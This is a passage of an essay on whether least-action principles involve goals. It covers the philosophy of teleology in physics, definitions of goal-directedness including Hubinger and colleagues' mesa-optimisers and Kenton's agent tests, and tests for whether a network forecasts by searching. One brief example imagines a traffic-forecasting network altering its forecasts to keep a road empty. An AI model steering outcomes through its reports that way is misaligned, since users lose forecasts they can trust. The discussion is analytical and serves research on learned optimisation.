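The claim about selection depends on what "possible" means. The candidate paths include one on which the ball rises to 3 metres, hovers for a second and drops, which no ball of that mass could do in that gravity. Katzav (2004), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action*, used the candidate paths to argue that the principle conflicts with dispositional essentialism, a popular theory in metaphysics on which the powers of objects account for everything they do. In Katzav's view, the principle presupposes that a system's action could have had other values, whereas fixed powers allow only one. Smart and Thébault (2015), in *Dispositions and the principle of least action revisited*, adopt the philosopher Alexander Bird's reply that the other paths need only be logically possible, meaning that one can describe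 them without contradiction. If Bird is right, the physicist picks the real path from a set of descriptions, as one might pick the largest number from a list, and this does not imply that anything in nature selects the path.

Selecting by outcome plausibly means acting for an end, but it is doubtful that the ball selects its path this way. In *On the Metaphysics of Least Action*, Smart and Thébault (2015) introduce the principle with a fable about a lazy plumber who has to run a pipe across a valley. He shifts the pipe every day, checks how much water arrives, and eventually uses calculus to find the route where small shifts make no difference. The plumber has an end, but the finished pipe would meet the same mathematical condition if a landslide had left it there. The ball's path also meets this condition, but nothing in its flight corresponds to the plumber's daily adjustments.

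It is also unclear what the ball would gain. Light that minimises its travel time at least succeeds in arriving sooner. The modern principle only requires the action to be stationary, and Glick sees no obvious sense in which a stationary path is the best one. Glick does not rule out a broader notion of teleology, in which a requirement on a whole process could count as an end, but thinks such an end would differ from familiar ones because it would be a feature of the ball's entire history rather than something the ball reaches at a particular time.

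### How Maupertuis's thrift failed

Historians usually attribute the decline of Maupertuis's reading to general philosophical attacks on final causes, or to Voltaire's satires of him. Veldman argues that the reading failed because nobody could express it consistently in mathematics. It required that action be something nature could expend, that nature expend as little of it as possible, and that the principle cover all physical processes.

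If nature economizes on action, the amount of action should have a meaningful zero and sign. Euler found that reversing the sign made no difference to the results, and that there might be no principled way to fix the absolute level. The formula could also be read another way. Distance is velocity times time, so adding up mv over distance is the same as adding up mv² over time. Leibniz's followers called mv² living force and believed that nature conserves it. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy asked whether nature was supposed to economize on this quantity or conserve it.

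Light reflecting from a concave mirror can maximise the action, which counted against the second demand. Veldman doubts that this alone was decisive. A determined defender could have replied that nature prefers a minimum wherever the geometry allows one.

That escape would have violated the third demand, which was already hard to meet. A balanced lever follows no path, so its action is zero however it is arranged. Nor does a rule for choosing paths determine how fast bodies move after a collision. Maupertuis wrote a separate version of the principle for each case. Euler then tried to prove that the version for bodies at rest was equivalent to the original. His proof assumed that if nature is sparing at each instant, it must also be sparing over a whole motion, which is not a mathematical theorem. He found that a constant *minus* the action is as small as possible, so the action itself is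 as large as possible. Euler responded that the difference between a maximum and a minimum does not matter in nature, even though his proof relied on the premise that nature is sparing.

Veldman's best evidence that such problems changed minds is a 1754 encyclopaedia article by Jean le Rond d'Alembert, which lists most of them. The evidence about Euler is more indirect. He stopped connecting action with purpose after 1753, and in 1760 he described the principle as a consequence of the impenetrability of bodies, but he never retracted his earlier view in print. Maupertuis continued to hold that action was connected with purpose.

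Most of this criticism does not apply to Leibniz's version, because it requires only that the real path be unique in some respect and does not identify a quantity being economized. But saddle points are a problem for it, because some nearby paths have exactly the same action as the real one. For the 4-second spring, adding a half-wave and a full wave to the motion leaves the action unchanged if the half-wave is about 1.96 times as large as the full wave, because their effects on the action cancel. The spring's path is therefore stationary but not unique in Leibniz's sense.

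### Equivalence with the equation of motion

Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who put least action at the centre of mechanics in 1788, called it a simple result of the laws of mechanics, not a metaphysical principle. In 1968, Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam argued similarly that one can generally state a physical law either moment by moment or over a whole path, and that the choice "depends on convenience alone". Glick calls this attitude deflationary. If least action is just another way of writing the Euler–Lagrange equation, any appearance of purpose comes from the notation.

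Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, identifies three arguments for this position and finds a weakness in each:

- We can derive the principle from the equations of motion. But we can also derive the equations from the principle and the Lagrangian, so the derivation does not show which is more basic.
- Causes come before their effects. But most physical laws are symmetrical in time, so this is not a problem for least action alone.
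- An object cannot follow several routes at once. But quantum experiments have called into question the assumption of locality behind this argument.

These replies make it reasonable to treat the action principle as no less basic than the equation of motion, but they give much weaker support to the idea that the principle involves ends. We can predict the ball's whole flight from the Euler–Lagrange equation without referring to a goal, so anyone who finds a goal in the action principle needs evidence besides the flight. This is a strong point for the deflationary view, even if that view is wrong that the principle is merely a convenience.

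### Feynman's sum over paths

Quantum theory offers a reason why the action is stationary. In Feynman's formulation, the probability that a particle gets from one place to another depends on every path between them. Each path contributes an arrow of the same length, whose angle in radians is the path's action divided by the reduced Planck constant, ħ (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). The probability is the square of the length of the arrow you get by adding all these arrows tip to tail.

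For an everyday object the angles are enormous and change rapidly from one path to the next. If we treat the thrown ball as a single particle and consider only parabolic paths, a path that peaks at a metres has action 4a²/3 − 40a/3. Near a peak of 3 metres, raising the peak by 1.2 × 10⁻³⁴ metres turns the arrow through a full circle. The arrows of neighbouring paths therefore point in all directions and cancel. Near 5 metres the action barely changes. Every path whose peak is within 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres of that height, about a hundredth of the width of a proton, has an arrow within half a turn of the one at exactly 5 metres. These arrows reinforce one another, leaving the classical flight.

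The cancellation only requires the action to be stationary, not smallest, so it also works for the spring's saddle points. A physicist can also calculate the sum for each place where the particle might turn up, so the final state used in the calculation doesn't have to be the particle's destination.

Ben-Menahem, in *Causation in science* (2018), argues that this explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of least action. In Glick's reconstruction of the argument, least action follows from the sum-over-paths theory as a limiting case, and because that theory does not involve ends, least action does not either.

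Glick disputes nearly every step. The derivation treats ħ as zero, although its actual value is not zero. Any successful quantum theory has to agree with classical mechanics at large scales, so the agreement does not show which theory explains the other. A derived principle can still describe something real, possibly including ends. Glick also does not accept that the sum over paths supplies an ordinary causal mechanism. Ripples in a pond interfere in physical space, whereas Feynman's paths run through an abstract space of configurations, and Feynman seems to have regarded them as a tool for making predictions.

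Glick is right about derived principles, since people have goals even though goals do not appear in the quantum theory of their atoms. But Ben-Menahem may not need a causal mechanism to answer Feynman's question of how light finds the right path, because in the sum over paths it doesn't have to find one. The calculation does not rank the paths by their action or discard the low-ranked ones. This removes the main reason for suspecting that light chooses a path, although it leaves open what, if anything, the arrows represent.

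### Explanation by constraint

Glick's own proposal uses an idea from the philosopher Marc Lange, who argues that some laws explain by limiting what any process could do, without describing causes. For example, the ball has 50 joules of energy throughout its flight. At a height of 3.2 metres, 32 of them are potential energy and the other 18 are kinetic, so the ball must be moving at 6 m/s. This explains the speed without tracing the pull of gravity from moment to moment or supposing that the ball aims to conserve its energy.

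Lange distinguishes constraints from coincidences, which are regularities that the various laws of motion merely happen to share. We would expect a constraint, unlike a coincidence, to hold even if those laws were different. Glick argues that least action is resilient in this way, at least within classical physics, because it carried over from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity. Lange is less sure, and remarks that people have more often interpreted the principle as a coincidence.

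How much this resilience matters depends on how we state the principle. If we allow any action, including those with extra variables, the principle excludes almost nothing and cannot explain much. If we allow only ordinary actions, it excludes more, but friction is an exception unless we treat the molecules that absorb the energy as part of the system. Glick's proposal works best for the stricter principle, applied to complete systems.

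Ben-Menahem also classes least action as a constraint, but she calls it causal because she counts any general constraint on change as causal. Neither her classification nor Lange's implies that the ball has a goal. According to Farr, Ben-Menahem regards her difference from Lange as partly one of terminology.

### Whether the other paths are real

Terekhovich takes the possible paths more literally than either of them. On this view the world has two levels, one of possible histories and one of actual ones. On the first level, a system moves along all its possible histories at once, and these combine into the single history we observe. The idea comes partly from Feynman and partly from Leibniz, who thought that all possible things strive to exist and that the richest compatible combination succeeds. Terekhovich suggests that action measures how strongly a possible history tends towards existence,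 and that the tendency is strongest when the action is least.

This view is attractive mainly because the system "does not need to 'choose' anything", since it takes every route. Terekhovich concludes that the least-action principle reflects how possible motions combine, not an economy of nature. So one can believe the alternatives are real without believing the system prefers any of them.

One difficulty with this view is that the real path's action is not always the smallest, and Terekhovich concedes that action and the tendency to exist cannot be exactly the same thing. The analogy with Feynman's sum over paths also fits poorly. Every path in the sum contributes an arrow of the same length, so no history is weighted more heavily than another. The classical path stands out because the arrows of nearby paths point in almost the same direction and add up. Terekhovich does not propose an observation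 that would distinguish real possible histories from useful fictions. Least-action laws do not seem to require the idea that histories compete for existence.

### Which theories of laws have room for the principle

Smart and Thébault ask whether the main philosophical theories of laws can accommodate least action. Followers of David Hume hold that laws are regularities and the most basic ones belong to the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens. Least action does well by this standard because one principle, combined with each system's Lagrangian, yields many different equations of motion.

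David Armstrong's theory holds that laws are real relations between properties, and that these relations make things happen as they do. On this theory, the law of least action would be that being a physical system necessitates having a stationary action. This creates a problem, because two laws would then govern gravity, least action and the ordinary law of gravitation. Smart and Thébault suggest that Armstrong's followers should keep the first and deny that the second is a law, which is a lot to give up for an elegant principle.

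Dispositional essentialism does not need governing laws. If objects have the powers they do, their paths will have stationary action, which is no more accidental than the powers themselves. Katzav objects that the explanation runs the other way, because physicists usually derive equations of motion from the principle. Smart and Thébault reply that deriving the equations this way is convenient but does not show that the principle explains them. David Hilbert largely used an action principle to derive the equations of general relativity, but Einstein derived them differently. *Dispositions and the Least Action Principle* (2023) also defends a metaphysics of powers, treating least action as part of the framework of classical physics and the powers as the charges involved in interactions.

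Thebault and Smart had taken a less accommodating view in *On the Metaphysics of Least Action* (2013). They described the principle as teleological, asked how an electron knows where it is going to end up, and concluded that only the Humean theory could comfortably accept it. In the 2015 version, they fit the principle into all three theories, but they set fundamental teleology aside at the start, so the paper does not refute the teleological reading. It still shows that a philosopher can treat least action as a genuine law, and even the most basic one, without saying that anything happens for the sake of an end.

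### What someone who learned the law would know

Suppose a student has learned to predict the ball's motion by finding the path of stationary action. If Maupertuis were right, the student would have found the quantity that nature is trying to save, but would not know from the formula alone that nature is trying to save it. Nothing in the ball's heights and speeds indicates this either.

On the deflationary view, this student and another who uses Newton's law know the same thing about the ball, but they may still think differently. Terekhovich quotes Feynman's remark that equivalent forms of the law of gravitation are "psychologically" far from equivalent for someone trying to guess new laws. A student who compares paths might generalise to new problems differently from one who adds up accelerations. Their methods would explain this difference, without the ball having a goal.

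The student could use the quantum explanation to understand why the method works, and could agree with Glick that it also limits how systems can behave. The student could also agree with Terekhovich that the discarded candidates correspond to something real, and could accept any of the three theories of laws that Smart and Thébault consider. None of these positions requires the student to represent the ball as wanting, preferring or aiming at anything, though Glick allows that a sufficiently broad definition of teleology might include the law.

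Leibniz's thin teleology comes closest to such a definition. McDonough argues that contemporary philosophers have dismissed it too quickly, because their own notions of teleology are often so thin that they have few good reasons to exclude it. If explaining a path by a property of the whole path is enough for teleology, then the student has learned an end along with the law. But that standard is very easy to meet, since even the cooling cup of coffee would have an end.

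## What counts as goal-directed computation

According to premise 4, when a network forecasts by searching for a stationary path, that search is goal-directed. If "goal-directed" is defined so loosely that a cooling cup of coffee has a goal, almost any computation qualifies, and the premise is true but uninformative. Researchers have proposed several stricter definitions that could settle whether the search is goal-directed, but these definitions often conflict.

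### Three claims about a predictor

A predictor might model the system as goal-seeking, compute by search, or have goals of its own. One can easily construct cases in which only one of these three claims is true.

A network that forecasts which way a mouse will turn might contain a variable for the mouse's goal, either cheese or water, and a table that gives the next step for each goal and position. This network models the mouse as goal-seeking, but it looks up each step instead of searching for it, and nothing in it favours one outcome for the mouse over another.

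The HUNT button in Taylor and Tuleja's display runs a program that only searches. It lowers the action of one path, has no other objective, and doesn't represent the apple as trying to get anywhere.

A juggler has goals of her own, such as finishing the act, but she might predict each ball's motion with a rule of thumb that subtracts 1 m/s from its upward velocity every tenth of a second. This rule doesn't require her to attribute goals to the ball or compare possible paths.

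Premise 4 is only about search.

### Searching for an option that scores well

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that "score high according to some objective function", which it represents explicitly. A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that fits this definition. Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between options.

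On this definition, producing a good result does not make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching. Most image classifiers are similar, because training optimises them for accuracy but running them involves no further optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Even a brick has one, since we can define an objective that gives 1 point for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. *Defining optimization* describes the same problem for physical systems, where one could call any path the target of the system that followed it. The action is a much less arbitrary description of a ball's flight, but it is still only a behavioural objective, because the ball does not represent its action or try out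 alternatives.

A network that searched for stationary paths would be an optimiser in this sense. The stationary path doesn't always have the least action, so the network would have to score each path by how little its action changes under small variations. This amounts to scoring how closely the path obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation, so the "goal" of the search would be to satisfy the equation of motion.

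If goal-directed computation means this kind of search, premise 4 is true by definition. But Hubinger and colleagues only assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by what a whole physical system does. An optimising system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it along the way.

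One example of an optimising system is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A team building a house is also an optimising system, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. According to Flint, a network that identifies faces by evaluating a fixed series of layers is not an optimising system. An ordinary next-state predictor also evaluates a fixed series of layers.

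The thrown ball fails this test. Suppose a gust of wind adds 1 m/s to its upward velocity at its 5-metre peak. One second later, when it should be landing, its height is

5 + 1 − 5 = 1 metre

The ball does not correct for this and lands about a tenth of a second late. Its new path still has stationary action between the peak and its position at 2 seconds. The action principle works equally well with either final height, so it does not make the ball return to the original one.

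The optimal controller described earlier, which sets its velocity to 5τ − y/τ when it has τ seconds left, follows the same path as the ball if nothing disturbs it, so an observer who saw only undisturbed flights could not tell them apart. But if someone lifts each of them by 1 metre at the peak, the ball is still 1 metre above the ground at the planned landing time, whereas the controller immediately sets its velocity to −1 m/s and lands on time.

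A light ray doesn't correct its course either. If we slide a glass plate 1 centimetre thick into its path at 45 degrees, the ray emerges about 3.3 millimetres to one side, continues in its original direction, and misses the spot it would otherwise have hit.

### Why frictionless motion cannot converge

The ball's failure is an instance of a general result, Liouville's theorem. Plot each possible state of a pendulum as a point on a plane, with position q on one axis and momentum p on the other. A patch of starting states moves across this plane as time passes. The rate at which its area grows, per unit of area, is

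∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p

Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q, so this becomes

∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

The patch can stretch and bend, but its area never changes. The same is true of volume in the larger state space of a system with many parts. Flint's definition requires a large basin of attraction to flow into a target set with a smaller volume, which is impossible if volume can't change.

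For the spring with unit mass and frequency, every state moves in a circle around the origin of the plane of position and velocity. A square patch of starting states rotates and returns to where it began after 6.28 seconds. With friction, so that dv/dt = −x − cv, the area of the patch shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᶜᵗ. If c = 0.5, less than 1% of the area is left after 10 seconds, and every motion dies away towards rest at x = 0. A pendulum making small swings obeys the same equations.

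The theorem allows positions to bunch together briefly, as when identical weights on springs meet again after half a period, or a lens focuses light rays to a point. But the weights arrive at different speeds and immediately separate.

Arbital's account has a related difficulty, since reversible laws never merge two states into one. Friction does not solve this, because two damped springs that start in different states never reach exactly the same state at the same time. But friction does shrink the difference between their states towards zero, which is enough for Flint's definition.

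The damped spring also has a Lagrangian, eᶜᵗ(½v² − ½x²), so a system with an action can still converge. This is consistent with Liouville's theorem because the momentum for this Lagrangian is eᶜᵗv instead of v, and the theorem holds for position and this momentum even as the velocity decays to zero. But a system whose Lagrangian is the usual kinetic minus potential energy cannot converge, and such systems are the clearest cases for premise 1.

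Flint correctly says that a satellite is not an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after being pushed. The essay later wrongly gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating motion that nearby motions approach. Without drag, nearby orbits do not approach one another.

A damped pendulum passes Flint's test, but few people would say it pursues a goal. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimisation, since people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. Flint treats the difference as one of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can recover from a push, but a robot programmed to move it there could also lift it over a barrier. The robot is also easier to retarget, because changing a few cells in its memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, while no tiny change would make the ball roll to a different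 place.

### Whether goals help to predict a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches the question by asking how an observer would predict a system's behavior. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer. An observer taking the physical stance would trace the electrical activity through the machine, while one taking the design stance would follow its program. Both methods are far too laborious for a good chess computer, so its opponent does better to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer will choose the most rational move.

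Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. If this makes the object's behaviour "reliably and voluminously predictable", it is an intentional system, and Dennett thinks being such a system is all there is to having beliefs.

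Dennett argues that this standard excludes things like lecterns. Supposing that a lectern wants to be at the centre of the civilised world correctly predicts that it will stay put, but we already knew that, so the supposed desire gives us no new predictive power. Lightning is a harder case. An electrician told Dennett that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground", and that one can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path. Dennett accepts that the strategy works a little even here. Similarly, supposing that light wants to arrive quickly predicts how it bends at the surface of water, provided we know where it ends up, but this adds nothing for someone who knows the law of refraction.

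In the later paper, Dennett treats having goals as less dependent on the observer than he did in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies for predicting it. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street without mentioning beliefs. They would still miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker could order the same 500 shares through countless different movements of the fingers and voice. The nudged ball lacks this kind of pattern, because there is no range of different motions by which it would still have landed on time.

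Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They start with equal odds that a system is an agent or a device. The probability that it is an agent, given its behaviour, is

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the behaviour across many possible agents, each of which usually takes the best action for some goal. M_d is the average across many possible devices, each of which reacts to its immediate circumstances. In the grid experiment, when an object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When an object went straight to a magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to one. The odds still favoured an agent when an object took an inefficient route, reaching a balloon in 66 steps when it could have taken 36, because so few routes led there.

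According to Orseau and colleagues, a falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "wanting to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The goal of making the action stationary would explain the parabola, but that description has to include a Lagrangian, a landing time and a landing place, whereas the device description needs only the acceleration, −10 m/s². The comparison also depends on how much planning adds to the complexity of a description. Orseau and colleagues warn that under one measure of complexity everything may look like an agent, because the measure does not count agents' use of Bellman's equation. They suggest penalising agents' goals more heavily to compensate.

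This approach can give a very different answer from a definition based on search. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can play at a high level without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider it agent-like because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. Hubinger's definition would exclude it unless it ran a search inside its layers.

This approach bears most directly on whether a network models the system it predicts as goal-seeking. Pressure to find short descriptions might lead a network to represent the goals of mice and Go players. There is much less reason for it to represent a ball or a pendulum as having goals.

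### Responding to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A system can produce the best possible result by accident without meeting this definition. The paper gives the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe, which is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

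Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right leads to the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If an experimenter reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese's chance of being on the right stays the same but the ice starts reversing most of the mouse's moves.

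The mouse cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it eats. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting causal links. Suppose the rule behind a decision D responds to a change in the rule that governs some variable W. W is an end if two conditions hold:

- The response continues after the experimenter removes W's effects on everything that depends on it.
- The response stops after the experimenter removes D's own effects.

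The cheese meets both conditions. The mouse's position does not meet the first, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A next-state predictor with fixed weights would normally not count as an agent either, even if it computed its forecasts by search.

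MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Their measure asks how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success at the goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. For a single decision D with n options, the score is

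max over π′ of E[ log π′(D) − log(1/n) ]

Here π′ ranges over those policies, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best such policy assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

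A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because multiplying the goal by any non-zero number, even a negative one, doesn't change the score. The sign of the action in a variational principle is similarly arbitrary. Easier goals produce lower scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policies scored lower because more policies would have reached it by chance.

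The measure is hard to apply to a ball, which has no obvious decisions. We could treat its velocity at each moment as a decision and low action as the goal. The ball would then get the maximum score, because only one path between its endpoints has the lowest action. But this would be circular, because the action is calculated from the velocities. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this kind of result, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs if the range of possible goals is broad enough. Using the landing place as the goal would avoid the circularity, but it would predict the velocities poorly because many different flights end in the same place.

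On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a next-state predictor can score zero or the maximum, depending on the goal. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence, and the predictor's forecasts normally have no effect on the pendulum. If the goal concerns the forecasts themselves, a deterministic predictor can score the maximum whether it searches for the answers or looks them up. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a network's algorithm could have advantages over measuring its behaviour, and they hope to extend their measure to a network's hidden states.

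These two definitions are more useful for deciding whether a predictor has ends of its own. A traffic forecast, for example, can affect traffic when drivers read it. If a network changed its forecasts to keep a certain road empty, and adjusted them to keep it empty when drivers began reacting differently, that would be evidence of such an end, whereas searching for an accurate forecast would not be.

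### Six systems compared

The columns of the table apply, in order, the definitions of Hubinger et al., Flint, Dennett, Orseau et al., Kenton et al., and MacDermott et al. Some verdicts, including most of those on the thermostat, come from these works or follow closely from their examples. The others come from applying the definitions to new cases. The chess engine in the table is one that looks ahead.

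| System | Searches internally | Converges despite disturbance | Goals help prediction | Agent or device | Adapts to changed effects | Score for a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in flight | No | No | No | Device | No | No clear decision |
| Light ray | No | No | Slightly | Device | No | No clear decision |
| Pendulum without friction | No | No | No | Device | No | No clear decision |
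| Pendulum with friction | No | Yes | Slightly | Device | No | No clear decision |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with heater and room | Slightly | Borderline | Only with its designers | High, for temperature |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, against weaker players | Yes | Agent | Only if it receives the new rules | High, for winning |

The definitions differ most on the thermostat. On most of them, the ball, the light ray and the frictionless pendulum, which are the three systems in the table that most clearly obey a variational principle, are not goal-directed. So a network trained on such systems isn't learning from examples of goal-directed behaviour in any demanding sense. If it computes in a goal-directed way, that has to come from how it makes its forecasts. A network trained on chess games, however, does learn from the behaviour of players who have goals.

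### Least action as inference

The free energy principle is more favorable to reading least-action paths as goal-directed. It concerns systems whose internal states interact with the outside world through a boundary. Surprisal measures how improbable the boundary's sensory states are, given a model of what causes them, and free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), given the path of the sensory states, the system's most likely path makes the total free energy along it stationary, so this total plays the role of the action. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, the principle "allows one to interpret internal dynamics" of certain systems as inference about what lies outside them.

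The cup of coffee shows how such a reading works. Its temperature T approaches the room's temperature R according to

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

Coffee at temperature T in a room at temperature R cools at a rate of k(T − R). Moving T down the slope of ½k(T − R)² gives the same rate. If T were an estimate of R with normally distributed errors, the squared difference would be the surprisal, apart from constants. We can therefore describe the coffee as gradually improving its estimate of the room's temperature.

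The objection is that this mistakes a model for the thing modelled. The squared difference appears in our description, but the coffee doesn't calculate it, just as a planet doesn't solve the differential equations that describe its orbit. The principle's proponents often say only that one can interpret a process as inference, which is weaker than saying that it is inference and is compatible with this objection. The weaker claim may be useful for modelling, but it gives us no reason to expect an objective inside the system.

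Proponents also distinguish between least action and planning. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, allow that following paths of least action makes a system goal-directed to some degree. They reserve the agentic kind of goal-directedness for systems that appear to plan, meaning those that model what would happen if they acted in different ways. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". This criterion is stricter than that of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who they say counted any process that restores an equilibrium as goal-directed.

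*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) similarly distinguishes two ways to calculate a system's behaviour. One follows the slope of free energy from moment to moment, and the other selects the whole path with the lowest expected free energy. Only the second involves choosing between paths. So even if the free energy principle is right about a pendulum, that doesn't imply a network has to predict the pendulum by search.

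### Three tests for a network

For premise 4, computation counts as goal-directed if it includes an internal search guided by a represented objective, as Hubinger requires, and if its output would change if the objective did, a condition similar to Kenton's. A network has to pass three tests to qualify.

The network must contain a **represented objective**, a quantity that scores possible paths, such as their action or how far they depart from the Euler–Lagrange equation. Finding a pendulum's energy inside the network would not be enough, because energy describes the present state and does not rank possible paths. A probe might find a suitable score, but an intervention is needed to show that the network's forecast depends on it.

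**Comparison of options.** The network must compute several candidate paths, or repeatedly revise one, and use their scores to determine the result. Flint's square-root program suggests a test: whether later layers correct a candidate path that an experimenter changes while the network is still computing. A network that computes each point from the previous ones would carry the error forward, so changing the ball's height at the peak from 5 to 6 metres would make every later height 1 metre too high. A network that searches for the path between fixed endpoints should return to the original answer.

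**Changed output when the objective changes.** Altering the score should make the network predict the path that the new score selects. The alteration must change the motion, and swapping v² for v⁴ would not change the motion of a free particle. Replacing ½v² − 10y with ½v² − 9y should make the ball's predicted velocity fall by 0.9 m/s every tenth of a second instead of 1 m/s.

The new output should also suit the new objective as a whole. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that sometimes wants a yellow cheese and a blue one, and at other times wants the same yellow cheese and a pink one. Planning to get all three is different from blending the behaviour that suits each pair, so a network that only blended two habits would respond to a combined objective differently from a planner.

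A local stepper could pass the third test without searching. If it calculated acceleration from a stored Lagrangian, changing the 10 to a 9 would change its forecast by exactly the right amount. Changing the constant −1 to −0.9 would do the same in a network that had learned only the two additions in the ball's update rule. An experimenter could distinguish a network that searches from these two only by finding the alternative paths it evaluated and discarded.

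## Computing a path by local steps or by searching whole paths

The Lagrangian can be used either to search for the stationary path or to derive a rule for stepping forward in time. According to premise 3, a network that represents the Lagrangian uses it to search. Tracking the thrown ball at half-second intervals shows that the two methods are closely related.

### The ball on a grid

Let y₀ to y₄ be the ball's heights at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. Over each interval, the velocity is roughly the change in height divided by 0.5, so the kinetic part of the action is the square of that change. Each middle height y adds 5y to the potential part. With both ends at height zero, the action is

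S = (y₁ − y₀)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (y₃ − y₂)² + (y₄ − y₃)² − 5(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

For the path to be stationary, the slope of S with respect to each middle height must be zero:

4yₖ − 2yₖ₋₁ − 2yₖ₊₁ − 5 = 0

which rearranges to

yₖ₊₁ = 2yₖ − yₖ₋₁ − 2.5

A local stepper uses this equation to get the next height from the last two. A ball launched at 10 m/s is 3.75 metres up after half a second, so the stepper starts with 0 and 3.75 and computes the next three heights: 5, 3.75 and 0.

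A whole-path search fixes the heights at both ends at zero, starts with a flat path and lowers S by gradient descent. If each round subtracts a quarter of the slope of S with respect to each middle height from that height, the new height is the average of the two neighbouring heights from the previous round, plus 1.25 metres.

| Round | Height at 0.5 s | Height at 1 s | Height at 1.5 s | Action |
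|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −15.63 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 1.88 | −23.44 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 3.75 | 2.81 | −29.30 |
| 10 | 3.63 | 4.84 | 3.63 | −31.22 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 3.75 | −31.25 |

The heights stop changing once all three slopes are zero. The heights then satisfy the stepper's equation, so both methods give the same path.

Physicists use this relationship to build simulators. *Variational discretization of the nonequilibrium thermodynamics of simple systems* (2017) describes variational integrators, in which a rule derived from an action on a grid gives the next position from the previous two. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that one such derivation leads to the Störmer–Verlet, or leapfrog, scheme. The ball's equation is an example of this scheme. Leapfrog programs use the Lagrangian without searching, so premise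 3 is false as a general claim about computation. It could still be true of trained networks if something about training favours search.

### What each method needs

The table compares the two methods for the ball. The search counts as finished when every height is within about 5 millimetres of its correct value.

| | Local stepping | Whole-path search |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The last two heights | The first and last heights and the time between them |
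| Memory | Two heights | Every height on the path |
| Work at 0.5 s intervals | 3 updates | 20 rounds of 3 updates |
| Work at 0.1 s intervals | 19 updates | About 560 rounds of 19 updates |

The search slows down on a finer grid because each round uses only neighbouring heights, so the influence of the fixed ends spreads by one point per round. Other search methods are faster. Newton's method solves the equations for all the middle heights together, and for the ball it needs only one round.

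*Finding Paths of Least Action with Gradient Descent* (Greydanus, 2023) computes a similar flight in three ways. The stepping program made 99 updates, and the descent program ran for 20,000 rounds. Greydanus copied the final height for the descent from the stepped solution, which a forecaster could not have done. The third method was the textbook formula for height as a function of time, which needs neither steps nor a search. A network could learn such a formula too.

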